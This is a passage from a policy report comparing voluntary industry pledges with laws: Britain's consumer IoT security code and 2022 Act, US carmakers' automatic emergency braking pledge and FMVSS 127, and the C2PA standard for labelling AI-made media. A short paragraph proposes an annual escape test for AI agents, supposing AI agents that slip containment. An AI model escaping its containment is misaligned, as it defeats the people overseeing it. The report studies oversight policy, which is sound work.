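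Buyers also couldn't tell how secure a device was. In a survey of 6,482 consumers, 72% of those who didn't rank security among their top four concerns said they assumed it was already built in. Manufacturers were competing to release products first, which gave them a reason to leave security for later.

DCMS estimated the net benefit of three policies over ten years: £3.7 million for a voluntary security label, about £1.1 billion for a compulsory label and £6.8 billion for a legal minimum standard, with a range of £0.4 billion to £16.4 billion for the last. These figures largely reflect its assumptions that 1.8% of manufacturers would use the voluntary label, the same share that had pledged to follow the Code, and that a legal minimum would halve the number of cybercrime incidents. The Which? tests are therefore stronger evidence for a law than this comparison.

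### Three duties and their enforcement

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, with regulations made in 2023, came into force on 29 April 2024. Manufacturers of consumer devices sold in Britain now have three duties:

- Each device's password must be unique, or the user must set it.
- The manufacturer must publish a way to report security flaws, and say when people who report one can expect an acknowledgement and progress updates.
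- The manufacturer must state the minimum period for which it will provide security updates.

Importers and retailers have duties too, so a shop can't simply blame its supplier.

The law covers less than the Code did. A company must give researchers a contact, but the three duties don't require it to fix the problems researchers report. It must say how long it will provide updates, but it can choose a short period. DCMS considered making all thirteen guidelines compulsory but decided this would burden small firms too heavily. It also wanted requirements that an inspector could test easily, because "products either meet these requirements or they do not". It planned to make more of the guidelines compulsory gradually.

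The regulator is the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS). Its *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024) explains its powers under the Act. OPSS can order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it. It can also fine the company up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 a day while a breach continues. According to *New connectable products regime* (2024), a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, OPSS announced before the regime began that it would take a risk-based approach to non-compliance.

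### What changed after April 2024

The first survey after the law took effect found the largest yearly rise in the series, from 24.0% to 35.6%. The next rise, to 40.5%, was smaller than the researchers had expected.

Since 2020 the researchers have also checked whether each policy says when a person reporting a flaw can expect a response. They based this test on the British legislation, so its results are more informative about the law. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) is the source of the 2023 and 2024 figures.

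| Makers with | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 339 | 295 | 292 |
| A policy without timelines | 65 | 66 | 63 |
| A policy with timelines | 42 | 97 | 136 |

From 2023 to 2024, the number of makers with a policy rose by 56. Policies with timelines account for 55 of that increase, and for all of the increase in 2025. The companies that published new policies were evidently writing them to a specification, and some identified it as the Act. Neve and Rogers list 16 companies that mentioned the Act on their websites, including TP-Link and Logitech. Casio, which had no reporting channel in 2023, later put up a page named after the Act. Hoover instead blocked new users from one of its appliance apps on the day the law took effect.

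The researchers also check popular devices at large retailers. The British row below covers only the three retailers they checked in all three years.

| Makers with a policy, among those stocked | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon UK, Currys and John Lewis | 23 of 41 (56%) | 31 of 45 (69%) | 39 of 45 (87%) |
| Five retailers in the European Union | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
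| Three retailers in the United States | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

By 2025 every maker in the samples from Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy. But at Amazon UK, six of the fifteen had none, and at Tesco four of fifteen. If their products fall under the Act, these are breaches that anyone could find with a web search, more than a year after the law took effect. (The 59% of makers worldwide without a policy isn't a rate of law-breaking, since many of them may not sell in Britain.)

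The companies that the law misses are probably the worst ones. Of the 68 makers that joined the survey in 2025, only 16 had a policy. On Walmart's American website, the researchers found a vehicle tracker with no brand name and another device whose brand sells trousers. Regulators can't easily fine companies like these because they are hard to identify.

Some companies comply only on paper. Casio's new page got full marks in the survey even though it led to a form that outsiders had no permission to open. Citizen's policy covered the app for its smart watch but not the watch. Peloton, which makes exercise machines, had a policy but answered only 11% of reports within the times recommended by the service that hosts the policy. Panesar and colleagues also found that companies with new policies often put them where a researcher with a flaw to report may not look. Some were in the legal section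 of a website, and others could be found only through a search engine.

It is unconfirmed whether OPSS has fined anyone under the Act, so the changes so far may owe more to the duty itself, and to retailers' worries about their own liability, than to punishment. The survey also doesn't measure harm. Companies can now learn of more flaws in their products, but attackers may not have hijacked fewer devices.

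### How much of the rise the law explains

The share of makers with a policy was already rising before the law took effect, by an average of 4.35 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022. Three more years at that rate would have brought it to 40.2% in 2025, and the survey found 40.5%. On these figures alone, the law might have made no difference.

This argument has two problems. The sample has included more obscure makers since 2023, so reaching the old trend line required a faster rise than before. The old trend also wasn't purely voluntary. In May 2019 the government published a proposal to make a reporting channel compulsory, and some manufacturers probably acted early. Only the first survey or so shows what companies did before the government proposed a specific law.

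The general trend also doesn't explain why nearly all the growth after 2023 was in policies with timelines. This is the best evidence that the law mattered, and it suggests that the law improved companies' policies, even if some companies would have written one anyway.

Foreign rules are a weaker rival explanation for the first jump. Britain was the first country to require makers of consumer devices to provide a reporting channel. Australia's matching rule didn't apply until March 2026, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply in full until December 2027. In 2024 and 2025 these rules could have had an effect only if companies prepared for them early, though a company that sells in all three markets had good reason to prepare for all the rules together. From 2026 it will be much harder to separate the effects of the foreign rules from those of Britain's.

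The retailers' figures are some evidence that the law had an effect in its first year, when the share rose by 13 points at the British shops, compared with about 5 in the European Union and 7 in the United States. In the second year the American shops gained the most. Part of that gain may be due to a change in sampling, because the researchers began limiting the American and European samples to 15 makers per shop, which cut Walmart's from 29. The British law may also explain part of it, because a company that writes a policy for its British customers usually puts it on a website that Americans can read too.

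The strongest evidence for leaving security to the market comes from 48 makers of connected devices for businesses, which the researchers also track and which the consumer law wasn't written for. In 2023, before the law took effect, 42 of them had a reporting policy, and 44 had one a year later. Business customers often employ people who can judge a product's security, and they lose money if it fails. A bank that buys AI agents is in a similar position and may well insist on containment. The people who couldn't reach Twitter in 2016 hadn't bought the cameras, so they had no such influence over the makers.

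The UK government still thinks that business devices need more protection. Its *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of Enterprise Connected Devices* proposes to begin once again with a code of practice.

### What the Code gave the law

Legislators reused much of the work that went into the voluntary code. During the review that produced it, officials consulted more than a hundred companies, academics and other interested parties. They published a draft in March 2018 and revised it after comments. When DCMS proposed a legal duty to provide a reporting channel, it copied the code's sentence almost word for word. Under the 2023 regulations, manufacturers can also meet the duties by complying with the matching parts of EN 303 645, so those that had already followed the standard had little left to do.

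Other governments took up the code more readily than manufacturers had. DCMS reports that Australia and India drafted codes with the same thirteen principles, and that Singapore and Finland based voluntary product-rating schemes on EN 303 645. Manufacturers therefore knew years in advance roughly what a law in Britain or elsewhere would require.

Legislators can do worse when they start without a well-tested text. Panesar and colleagues reviewed a 2025 draft of the technical standard for handling flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act, and thought that its drafters hadn't consulted security researchers. The draft mixed up reporting a flaw to a manufacturer with reporting one to the authorities. It would also have let companies take reports of security flaws through their ordinary customer service address, which Panesar and colleagues say has "historically been disastrous".

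## Carmakers' promise on automatic braking and the rule that followed

Carmakers in the United States kept a voluntary promise far better than device makers followed Britain's code. In 2016 twenty of them promised to put automatic emergency braking (AEB) in nearly every new car they made for the American market, and by 2023 all twenty had reported doing so. But the promise set a low standard for the systems. In 2024 the federal government set a much higher one, and the industry went to court to block it.

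Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash, then warns the driver. If the driver doesn't react quickly enough, it applies the brakes.

### What the carmakers promised

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, brokered the promise with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. They challenged the industry in September 2015 to make AEB standard. Ten companies agreed that month and ten more by March 2016, and together they accounted for more than 99% of the American market. IIHS (2016) set out the terms:

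- Cars and light trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds (about 3,900 kilograms) fully loaded would nearly all have AEB in the production year starting on 1 September 2022. In practice "nearly all" meant 95%, and cars with manual gearboxes got two more years.
- Trucks between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds would follow by September 2025.
- In the institute's track tests, the system had to cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The car also had to warn the driver early enough to meet some of NHTSA's existing criteria.
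- Each company would report its progress every year in a public file. NHTSA and IIHS would publish the results, with help from Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation.

A car that approached an obstacle at 25 mph and hit it at 15 would pass. The terms didn't cover pedestrians, set no targets for the years before 2022, and included no penalty for failure. Each company vouched for its own systems. IIHS defended the performance threshold, saying that cars with such systems were already having fewer crashes and that companies were free to exceed it.

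### The yearly tallies

The table shows the share of light vehicles from five of the companies that had a qualifying system. The figures up to 2019 come from NHTSA, and the rest from IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) and its later updates. Fiat Chrysler became part of Stellantis in 2021.

| Production year ending in August | Companies that had reached 95% | Toyota | Ford | General Motors | Fiat Chrysler / Stellantis | Jaguar Land Rover |
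|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | 56% | 1% | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| 2018 | 2 | 90% | 6% | 24% | 10% | 0% |
| 2019 | 4 | 92% | 65% | 29% | 10% | 0% |
| 2020 | 10 | 97% | 91% | 47% | 14% | 0% |
| 2021 | 12 | 97% | 96% | 58% | 43% | 60% |
| 2022 | 15 | over 95% | 98% | 73% | 96% | 75% |
| 2023 | 20 | over 95% | 98% | 98% | 96% | 99% |

(The early figures are a little unreliable. NHTSA first put BMW at 58% for 2017 and later at 28%.)

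Across all twenty companies, the share of vehicles with automatic emergency braking was about 30% in 2017 and, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*, about 50% a year later. Tesla and Mercedes-Benz had equipped nearly all their vehicles by the first tally. Four other companies were still between 70% and 75% in 2022, and each gained 24 to 26 percentage points in the final year. Stellantis had gained 53 points the year before.

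These late jumps are hard to explain without the deadline, since customers of four different companies are unlikely to have all started demanding AEB in the same twelve months. Parts shortages may account for some of the pattern, though. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) attributes Honda's dip from 96% to 93% to supply problems, and Honda was at 100% a year later.

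Jaguar Land Rover's zeros show why the promise needed a performance test, even a weak one. Consumer Reports found some form of AEB standard on 92% of the company's 2020 models, according to IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019). None counted toward the promise because the systems didn't meet its terms.

Carmakers made less progress with heavier trucks. In 2016 they promised AEB on virtually all of them, but IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) describes the target as 95% of a company's total output, including heavier trucks. General Motors already met that target in 2023 with AEB on only 6% of its heavier trucks, because most of its vehicles were light. Stellantis was the only company still short, with 47% of its heavier trucks equipped. It is unconfirmed whether Stellantis has since met the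 target.

### How many crashes it prevented

IIHS estimated in 2016 that systems at the promised level would cut rear-end crashes by 40%. By the time of the first tally, it said that AEB with a warning cuts them by half and a warning alone by nearly a third. It cites its own research and real-world crash data, but doesn't explain in its announcements how it compared cars with and without AEB. The method matters because AEB was at first optional on many cars. If careful drivers were more likely to buy it, their cars would have had fewer crashes anyway.

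In 2016 the institute also forecast that the promise would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025. By 2019 it had raised the forecast to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries, and it repeated those figures in 2023. The forecast may have risen because carmakers had moved faster than the institute expected. The higher estimate of AEB's effectiveness doesn't explain the increase, because the institute was already using that estimate in 2017 alongside the old forecast.

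Both figures are forecasts. The 2016 forecast also assumes that, without the promise, AEB would have become standard only when a federal rule took effect, which NHTSA thought could not realistically happen before 2025. If most carmakers would have installed AEB by then without a promise or a rule, the promise prevented far fewer crashes than forecast.

### Whether a rule would have been slower

NHTSA estimated that the promise would make AEB standard three years sooner than a rule could. The agency's slow rulemaking makes this believable. *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, an opinion piece in the truckers' magazine Land Line, cites a Congressional Research Service count of 22 rules that Congress ordered from NHTSA between 2012 and 2015. By 2022 the agency had issued six of them, all late.

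The AEB rule has also been slow. Congress ordered it in November 2021, NHTSA issued it in May 2024, and the original deadline for most carmakers was September 2029. Under their promise, carmakers put AEB in nearly all new light vehicles six years before that deadline.

But the rule requires much better systems than the 2016 promise did. If NHTSA had required only the 2016 level of performance, carmakers would have needed far less time to comply. The promise may also have slowed the rule by making it seem less urgent, as in economic models where companies act early to head off a law. Congress eventually ordered a rule, but nobody can tell whether it would have acted sooner without the promise.

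It is equally hard to tell how fast AEB would have spread without the promise. Almost every carmaker signed, so there is no group of non-signers for comparison, and the first tally came a year after the promise. The late jumps are also hard to attribute to the promise alone, because Congress ordered the rule shortly before most of them, and a company that expected an eventual AEB requirement had less reason to hold out.

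Pedestrian detection is a rough comparison, because it spread without being part of the promise. Consumer Reports said in the 2018 tally that a third of models already had advanced features of this kind, and in 2023 that a new car's AEB typically included pedestrian detection. IIHS had made it a condition of its safety awards, which carmakers like to advertise. So ratings and competition can spread a safety feature by themselves, though pedestrian detection was cheaper to add because cars with AEB already had sensors and automatic brakes.

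The promise probably changed little at Mercedes-Benz or Tesla but led the slowest companies to make AEB standard some years earlier. That is still a real gain, because many of their customers would never have paid extra for it.

### What the 2024 rule requires

Consumer Reports helped monitor the promise but wanted it to go further. In the first tally, it called for AEB that worked at highway speeds and detected pedestrians. In 2021, it asked NHTSA for a standard requiring AEB to detect cyclists as well and to work at night (*Two more automakers cross finish line*). Other critics objected that without government regulation, nobody can guarantee how well the systems work, according to a Reuters report published by Boursorama (*Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*).

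They have a point about enforcement, since the carmakers' promise relied on embarrassment and the possibility of a law. When General Motors and Fiat Chrysler lagged in 2019, Consumer Reports could only say that the companies were letting their customers down and that further delay would show the need for a mandatory standard.

The federal rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarises its requirements.

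| | 2016 promise | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid hitting it at up to 62 mph, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them, and brake automatically at up to 45 mph |
| Darkness | No requirement | Detect pedestrians in the dark as well as in daylight |
| Vehicles covered | 95% of those up to 8,500 pounds, with heavier ones later | All new ones up to 10,000 pounds |
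| Who certifies the system | The carmaker | The carmaker |
| Consequence of failing | Bad publicity | The carmaker can't legally sell the vehicle |

A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so stopping from 62 mph requires the brakes to absorb nearly ten times as much energy as slowing the same car from 25 to 15 mph. The sensors also have to detect the danger from much farther away.

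Many carmakers had gone well beyond the promise by the time NHTSA wrote the rule. By 2022 most companies' standard systems earned the top grade in the IIHS test, and IIHS dropped the test from its award criteria because it no longer separated good systems from mediocre ones. But IIHS found that most pedestrian detection worked poorly in the dark, when fatal pedestrian crashes are most common. It added a night test to the criteria and petitioned NHTSA to require detection in the dark.

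Progress since then has been uneven. In NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB still struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Carmakers have less commercial reason to protect pedestrians than occupants, because pedestrians don't choose the car that might hit them.

NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. IIHS had forecast that the promise would prevent 20,000 injuries in total by 2025. The comparison is very rough, because the two organisations used different methods and IIHS counted only the early years, when most cars on the road were too old to have AEB. Still, the rule seems to add a great deal to what the promise achieved. NHTSA estimated that the rule would cost $354 million a year and bring net benefits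 of between $5.82 billion and $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes.

### The lawsuit and the delay

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group whose members include General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen, asked NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider the rule. The agency made small changes in November but kept the deadline. The Alliance sued in January 2025, arguing that carmakers could hardly comply with the technology available. After the change of administration that month, the government asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the rule, and the court agreed. The case was still pending in late November 2026.

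On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. It also asked for comments on possible technical changes. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the proposal, though some headlines reported the extension as settled. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". According to Land Line, the agency worries that under the current deadline carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so be barred from selling them.

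Consumer Reports disagrees, pointing out in *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* that NHTSA had already shown the standard to be feasible. Both sides could be right, because a few good cars can pass a test that most of the market would fail. Carrier Management (2024) quotes IIHS president David Harkey, who called even the original five-year wait unnecessary. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that found the new delay "particularly confounding" because the government is hurrying to approve driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

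The industry's best argument is that the rule could cause false braking. A system that must work at high speed has to react from farther away, so it may brake for something harmless. The Alliance predicts erratic braking that will frustrate drivers. Truck drivers already report AEB stopping for shadows and guardrails, and since 2023 NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints about false braking in certain Freightliner trucks. This is weak evidence about the rule for cars, because trucks handle very differently, but a badly chosen requirement could make some crashes more likely.

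The industry also won a one-year delay in NHTSA's plan to include pedestrian braking in its star ratings from the 2026 model year. The delay came after the Alliance complained that the agency hadn't published the test procedures, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*.

### Speed against performance

A weak safeguard can do more good than a stronger one that arrives years later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the promise prevents 10 units of harm a year from 2023 and the rule prevents 25 a year from 2031. By 2031 the promise has prevented 80 units. If it had no effect on the rule's timing, all 80 are a gain. But if the rule would have arrived sooner without the promise, it would have prevented 25 units in each year of the delay, so a delay of more than about three years would cancel the gain.

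The carmakers' promise probably does better on this test, because NHTSA is slow even when Congress gives it a deadline. But IIHS didn't regard the promise as a substitute for a rule. When the last five companies met the target in 2023, Harkey welcomed the coming regulation because it would set the progress "in stone" and build on it.

The promise also had advantages that most voluntary schemes lack. Twenty companies made almost all the cars, so the brokers could get them all into the same meetings. Anyone could understand the yearly figure, and the tallies showed which companies were at the bottom. The brokers had a track test that separated real systems from nominal ones, and IIHS could buy the cars and test them itself.

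The AI industry shares the first advantage, since the signatories of the White House Accord include most of the leading American developers, but it doesn't yet have the others. The Accord's minimum standards might help, but a standard that only requires a company to monitor its agents would be like a promise to install brakes without specifying how much they must slow the car. A closer equivalent to the carmakers' promise would be an escape test that outsiders could repeat, with each company's results published every year.

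## The open standard for labelling AI-made media

Content Credentials is a technical standard for recording how someone made an image, video or sound recording, including whether they used AI. If every company that handles a fake photograph follows the standard, a person scrolling past it sees a label identifying it as AI-made. The AI industry already shares this design, and outsiders can test it with a simple experiment.

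Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing the standard in 2021. Their group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), publishes a specification that anyone can use, and free open-source software can write and check the records. By early 2026 the coalition had more than 6,000 members and affiliates, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. It therefore resembles the alliance around NVIDIA's OpenShell, but has had five years to show results.

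### One image from creation to display

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded street and posts it on Instagram.

OpenAI's software attaches a manifest, a set of statements about which tool made the picture and whether AI was involved. It also computes a short fingerprint of the image data, includes it in the manifest and signs the result with a secret key. A certificate, similar to the ones websites use for HTTPS, ties the key to OpenAI. If anyone later changes the protected part of the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches. A camera can sign a real photograph in the same way. In October 2023, Leica sold the first consumer camera that did so, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

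If the person then edits the picture, Adobe's programs can add a signed record of the changes, but a program that doesn't support the standard may drop the existing record or leave one that no longer matches the picture.

Saving the file can also remove the record. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test on Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The site's download button kept the credentials, but a right-click and "Save as" produced a video without them. A screenshot also lacks them, because it is a new picture.

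Instagram processes the picture when it is uploaded, and on most platforms this processing strips the manifest. A platform can read the manifest first and attach a new one afterwards, but only if its engineers have built those steps. It also has to decide whether to show viewers what it read. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the standard's main promoters, told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that platforms sometimes use the data internally without displaying it. Even a platform that shows a label may put it in the description, where people have to click to find it.

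Finally, a viewer may download the picture and post it on another platform. If Instagram has removed the record, that platform can't read it.

A missing record therefore proves nothing, since it can disappear at any of these steps without anyone intending to deceive. The long chain also makes adoption harder than it was for HTTPS, where browsers already recognised the certificates that site owners installed. If the AI tool, editing program, upload system and display system each handled the record correctly 80% of the time (an invented figure), the label would reach viewers on only 41% of images (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

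Platforms also have a commercial reason to neglect their part. Viewers benefit from labels, but some studies find that people engage less with labelled posts, according to *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026).

### What happened when testers uploaded AI media

Journalists and researchers have tested the chain by making AI images and videos, posting them, and checking for labels.

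| Test | Uploads | Platforms | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, October 2025 | One video, posted to each | 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 5 | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | 5 | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads of 17 files | 4 | 36 (61%) |

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested eight platforms with a Sora clip, after confirming that it carried Content Credentials. All eight removed them. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip wasn't real, but viewers had to open the description to see the notice, which didn't mention AI.

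In Indicator's first audit, Google and Meta regularly failed to label media from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, found improvement on every platform except Instagram, which labelled 15 of 105 images. The results depended partly on which device the tester uploaded from.

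Some of those failures came from companies using different marks. Meta's AI tool added a simpler tag in a format from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a news industry standards body, while OpenAI and Google used C2PA's format. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, Instagram recognised some of the Meta images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't.

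In the September test, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten popular AI tools to generate a hyperrealistic person walking down a street, posted the files from an empty account, and checked them 24 hours later. Six of the tools wrote Content Credentials that a free checker could verify. Grouping the results by tool gives a rough idea of whether the standard helps.

| Platform | Labelled, from tools that write Content Credentials | Labelled, from the other tools |
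|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 11 of 11 | 3 of 6 |
| TikTok | 7 of 11 | 3 of 6 |
| X | 7 of 11 | 0 of 6 |
| YouTube | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Total | 28 of 38 (74%) | 8 of 21 (38%) |

So the standard probably helps, though the sample is tiny and the tools differ in other ways. Some files also carried a watermark, which a platform might have detected instead. Instagram's perfect score in the first column is a big change from March, but Rijsbosch and colleagues used far fewer files than Indicator did.

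They also downloaded their posts to see what was left in the files. Most of the original marks were gone, and the only ones left were those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its AI label into the downloaded file, where another platform could read it.

### Membership and behaviour

A company's membership in the coalition doesn't reliably predict how it treats the labels. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, were all on the steering committee when none of their platforms kept the Post's credentials. Indicator reported in March that Meta didn't seem to add Content Credentials to images from its own AI tool, and Rijsbosch and colleagues still found none in September.

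TikTok and YouTube both say they use C2PA data to detect AI media. TikTok is an ordinary member of the coalition, and YouTube's owner, Google, helps run it. Yet in September both platforms failed to label OpenAI's files, which carried valid credentials. X left the coalition after Elon Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, and does not say how it detects AI media. It still labelled OpenAI's files, and it did as well as TikTok on files from tools that write the credentials.

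The number of members is also a poor measure of how often people encounter the records. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that in July, 15 of 6,845 images collected for one of its monitoring projects (0.22%) had a C2PA manifest. A platform can't warn people about files without a record, the way Chrome warned them about unencrypted websites, because so few genuine photographs have one that the warning would appear on almost everything.

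### The posts that matter most

The testers used files with their marks intact, which is the easiest case. To see what happens to ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 in late August 2026, using both topic words, such as "war" and "flood", and terms for AI as search words. They examined 500 by eye. Among the 400 found with topic words, they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning fakes that a viewer could take for real. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform's AI label.

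The count is uncertain because people can no longer reliably recognise AI images. The reviewers marked a post as fake only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. But the result is about what one would expect of a voluntary record. Someone who wants viewers to believe in an invented bombing can remove the record by taking a screenshot, or use a tool that never writes one. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views, which means that many people had seen them before anyone checked.

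### What the standard's supporters say

Supporters answer that adoption takes time, as a Google spokeswoman told the Post. Parsons predicted in October 2025 that more platforms would soon display the data, and the later audits partly support his prediction. Web encryption also took years to spread after free certificates became available, so the low figures of 2025 don't prove that the standard will fail.

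They can also point to progress at the start of the chain, where Adobe, Google and OpenAI now write the records and camera makers have built the standard into their products. OpenAI has also dealt with one of the standard's known weaknesses. Its *Advancing content provenance* acknowledges that uploads, resizing and screenshots can remove metadata, so the company also adds Google's SynthID, an invisible watermark that is part of the image itself. This may be why some of the marks survived in September.

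Their third reply is that the standard was never meant to catch every fake. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes it as a way to declare and verify where a file came from, so that people can tell camera images from AI images. This helps an honest newspaper show how it obtained a photograph, but it is much less useful against a liar, who can leave that information out.

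This defence is fair to the engineers, but it is a problem for anyone who offers the standard as a substitute for regulation, because a safeguard against deception has to work when someone is trying to deceive. According to the Post, tech companies made the standard part of their response to officials who wanted safeguards.

### Whether a surviving record is reliable

Even a provenance record that stays attached to its file may be wrong. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed the security of the C2PA specification and several products built on it. They found that the underlying cryptographic components were sound but that C2PA had combined them badly.

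In one example, a photographer, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image as if the camera had produced it. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid, while another company's tool reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked, because the specification makes checking for revocation optional.

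The specification also lets a device leave some data outside the protected part of the file, so that people can delete private details such as their location. On Google's Pixel 10 Pro, the researchers used this to replace a photograph's location with a false one without breaking the signature. In another case, a photograph from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed a check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

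C2PA certifies products, but Golaszewski and colleagues say the certification relies largely on what makers report about themselves and doesn't examine how the products work. They advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. C2PA and Google have since adopted some of the suggested fixes, but version 2.4 of the specification, released in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

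### What California and the EU now require

Legislators in California and the European Union have turned parts of this voluntary system into legal duties.

| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | California: AI providers with more than a million monthly users | Put a hidden mark in AI images, video and audio, offer a visible one, and provide a free detection tool |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: providers of generative AI | Put machine-readable marks in AI output; tools already on the market had until 2 December |
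| 2 August 2026 | EU: those who use AI to make deepfakes, except private individuals | Visibly disclose that the material is AI-made |
| 1 January 2027 | California: platforms with more than two million monthly users | Detect and display records of origin, and don't knowingly strip them |
| 1 January 2027 | California: sites that host AI systems for download | Don't knowingly offer systems that leave out the hidden mark |
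| 1 January 2028 | California: makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Offer a hidden mark, switched on by default |

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, with enforcement due to start in January 2026. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) shows that an amendment signed in October 2025 delayed the start to August 2026 and extended the law to platforms, hosting sites and devices. Legislators dropped a provision from an earlier draft that would also have banned tools made mainly to remove the hidden marks. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts separately, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). If a court treated a platform's failure as one violation a day, the penalty for a full year would be about $1.8 million, a small sum for a company like Meta. The penalty would be far larger if the court counted every file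 stripped of its marks as a violation.

The governor signed a further amendment on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reprints the text, which revises the platforms' duties and doesn't name C2PA. Platforms have to act on a record only if it follows, or works with, "widely adopted specifications issued by an established standards-setting body". The law therefore depends on the industry to produce and adopt a standard, without which platforms would have nothing to display.

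C2PA's specification is the obvious candidate, but a platform's lawyers might dispute whether it qualifies. Golaszewski and colleagues wrote in April that it was not an international standard, but by July the coalition was calling it one. It would be odd for a company on the coalition's steering committee to argue that the specification doesn't qualify.

Another proposal, SB 1000, would extend California's law to AI providers of any size. It was still pending in August, when TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* quoted the bill's finding that "AI provenance technology is still developing". Whether the bill has since become law is unconfirmed.

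The EU duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, which doesn't name C2PA either. The European Commission published a code of practice in June 2026 to help companies comply. Signing is voluntary, but according to the Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026), enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Whether the code names C2PA is unconfirmed. In a statement released by Senator Josh Becker's office, the experts who led the work on marking said their rules matched California's. One system of marks might therefore satisfy both.

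Article 50 doesn't require a social network to keep or show the marks that AI providers must add. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and lists prominent labels as one possible measure, but a platform can choose others. California's rule against stripping records therefore deals more directly with the failure that testers keep finding.

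### Whether behaviour changed before the duties applied

Platforms improved their labelling before the duties under either California's law or the AI Act took effect. Four of the five platforms in Indicator's audits labelled a larger share of AI media in March 2026 than in October 2025. YouTube introduced a new detection system in May. In January, X had no specific labelling measures apart from users' notes, according to a UK parliamentary briefing cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues. By August, X was applying AI labels automatically.

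Supporters of voluntary standards can fairly claim some credit for this. But legislators had passed both laws in 2024, and California had enacted its rules for platforms ten days before Indicator published its first audit. Companies knew that legal requirements were coming, as British device makers did once the government had proposed a law. The journalists' tests also embarrassed the companies, and nobody can separate the effect of those tests from that of the approaching deadlines.

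The evidence is a little clearer for companies that make AI tools. OpenAI, Google and Adobe were marking at least some of their output well before August 2026. Others publicly committed to watermarks only after the laws took effect, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. The laws may therefore have prompted some companies to act when the coalition had not persuaded them to.

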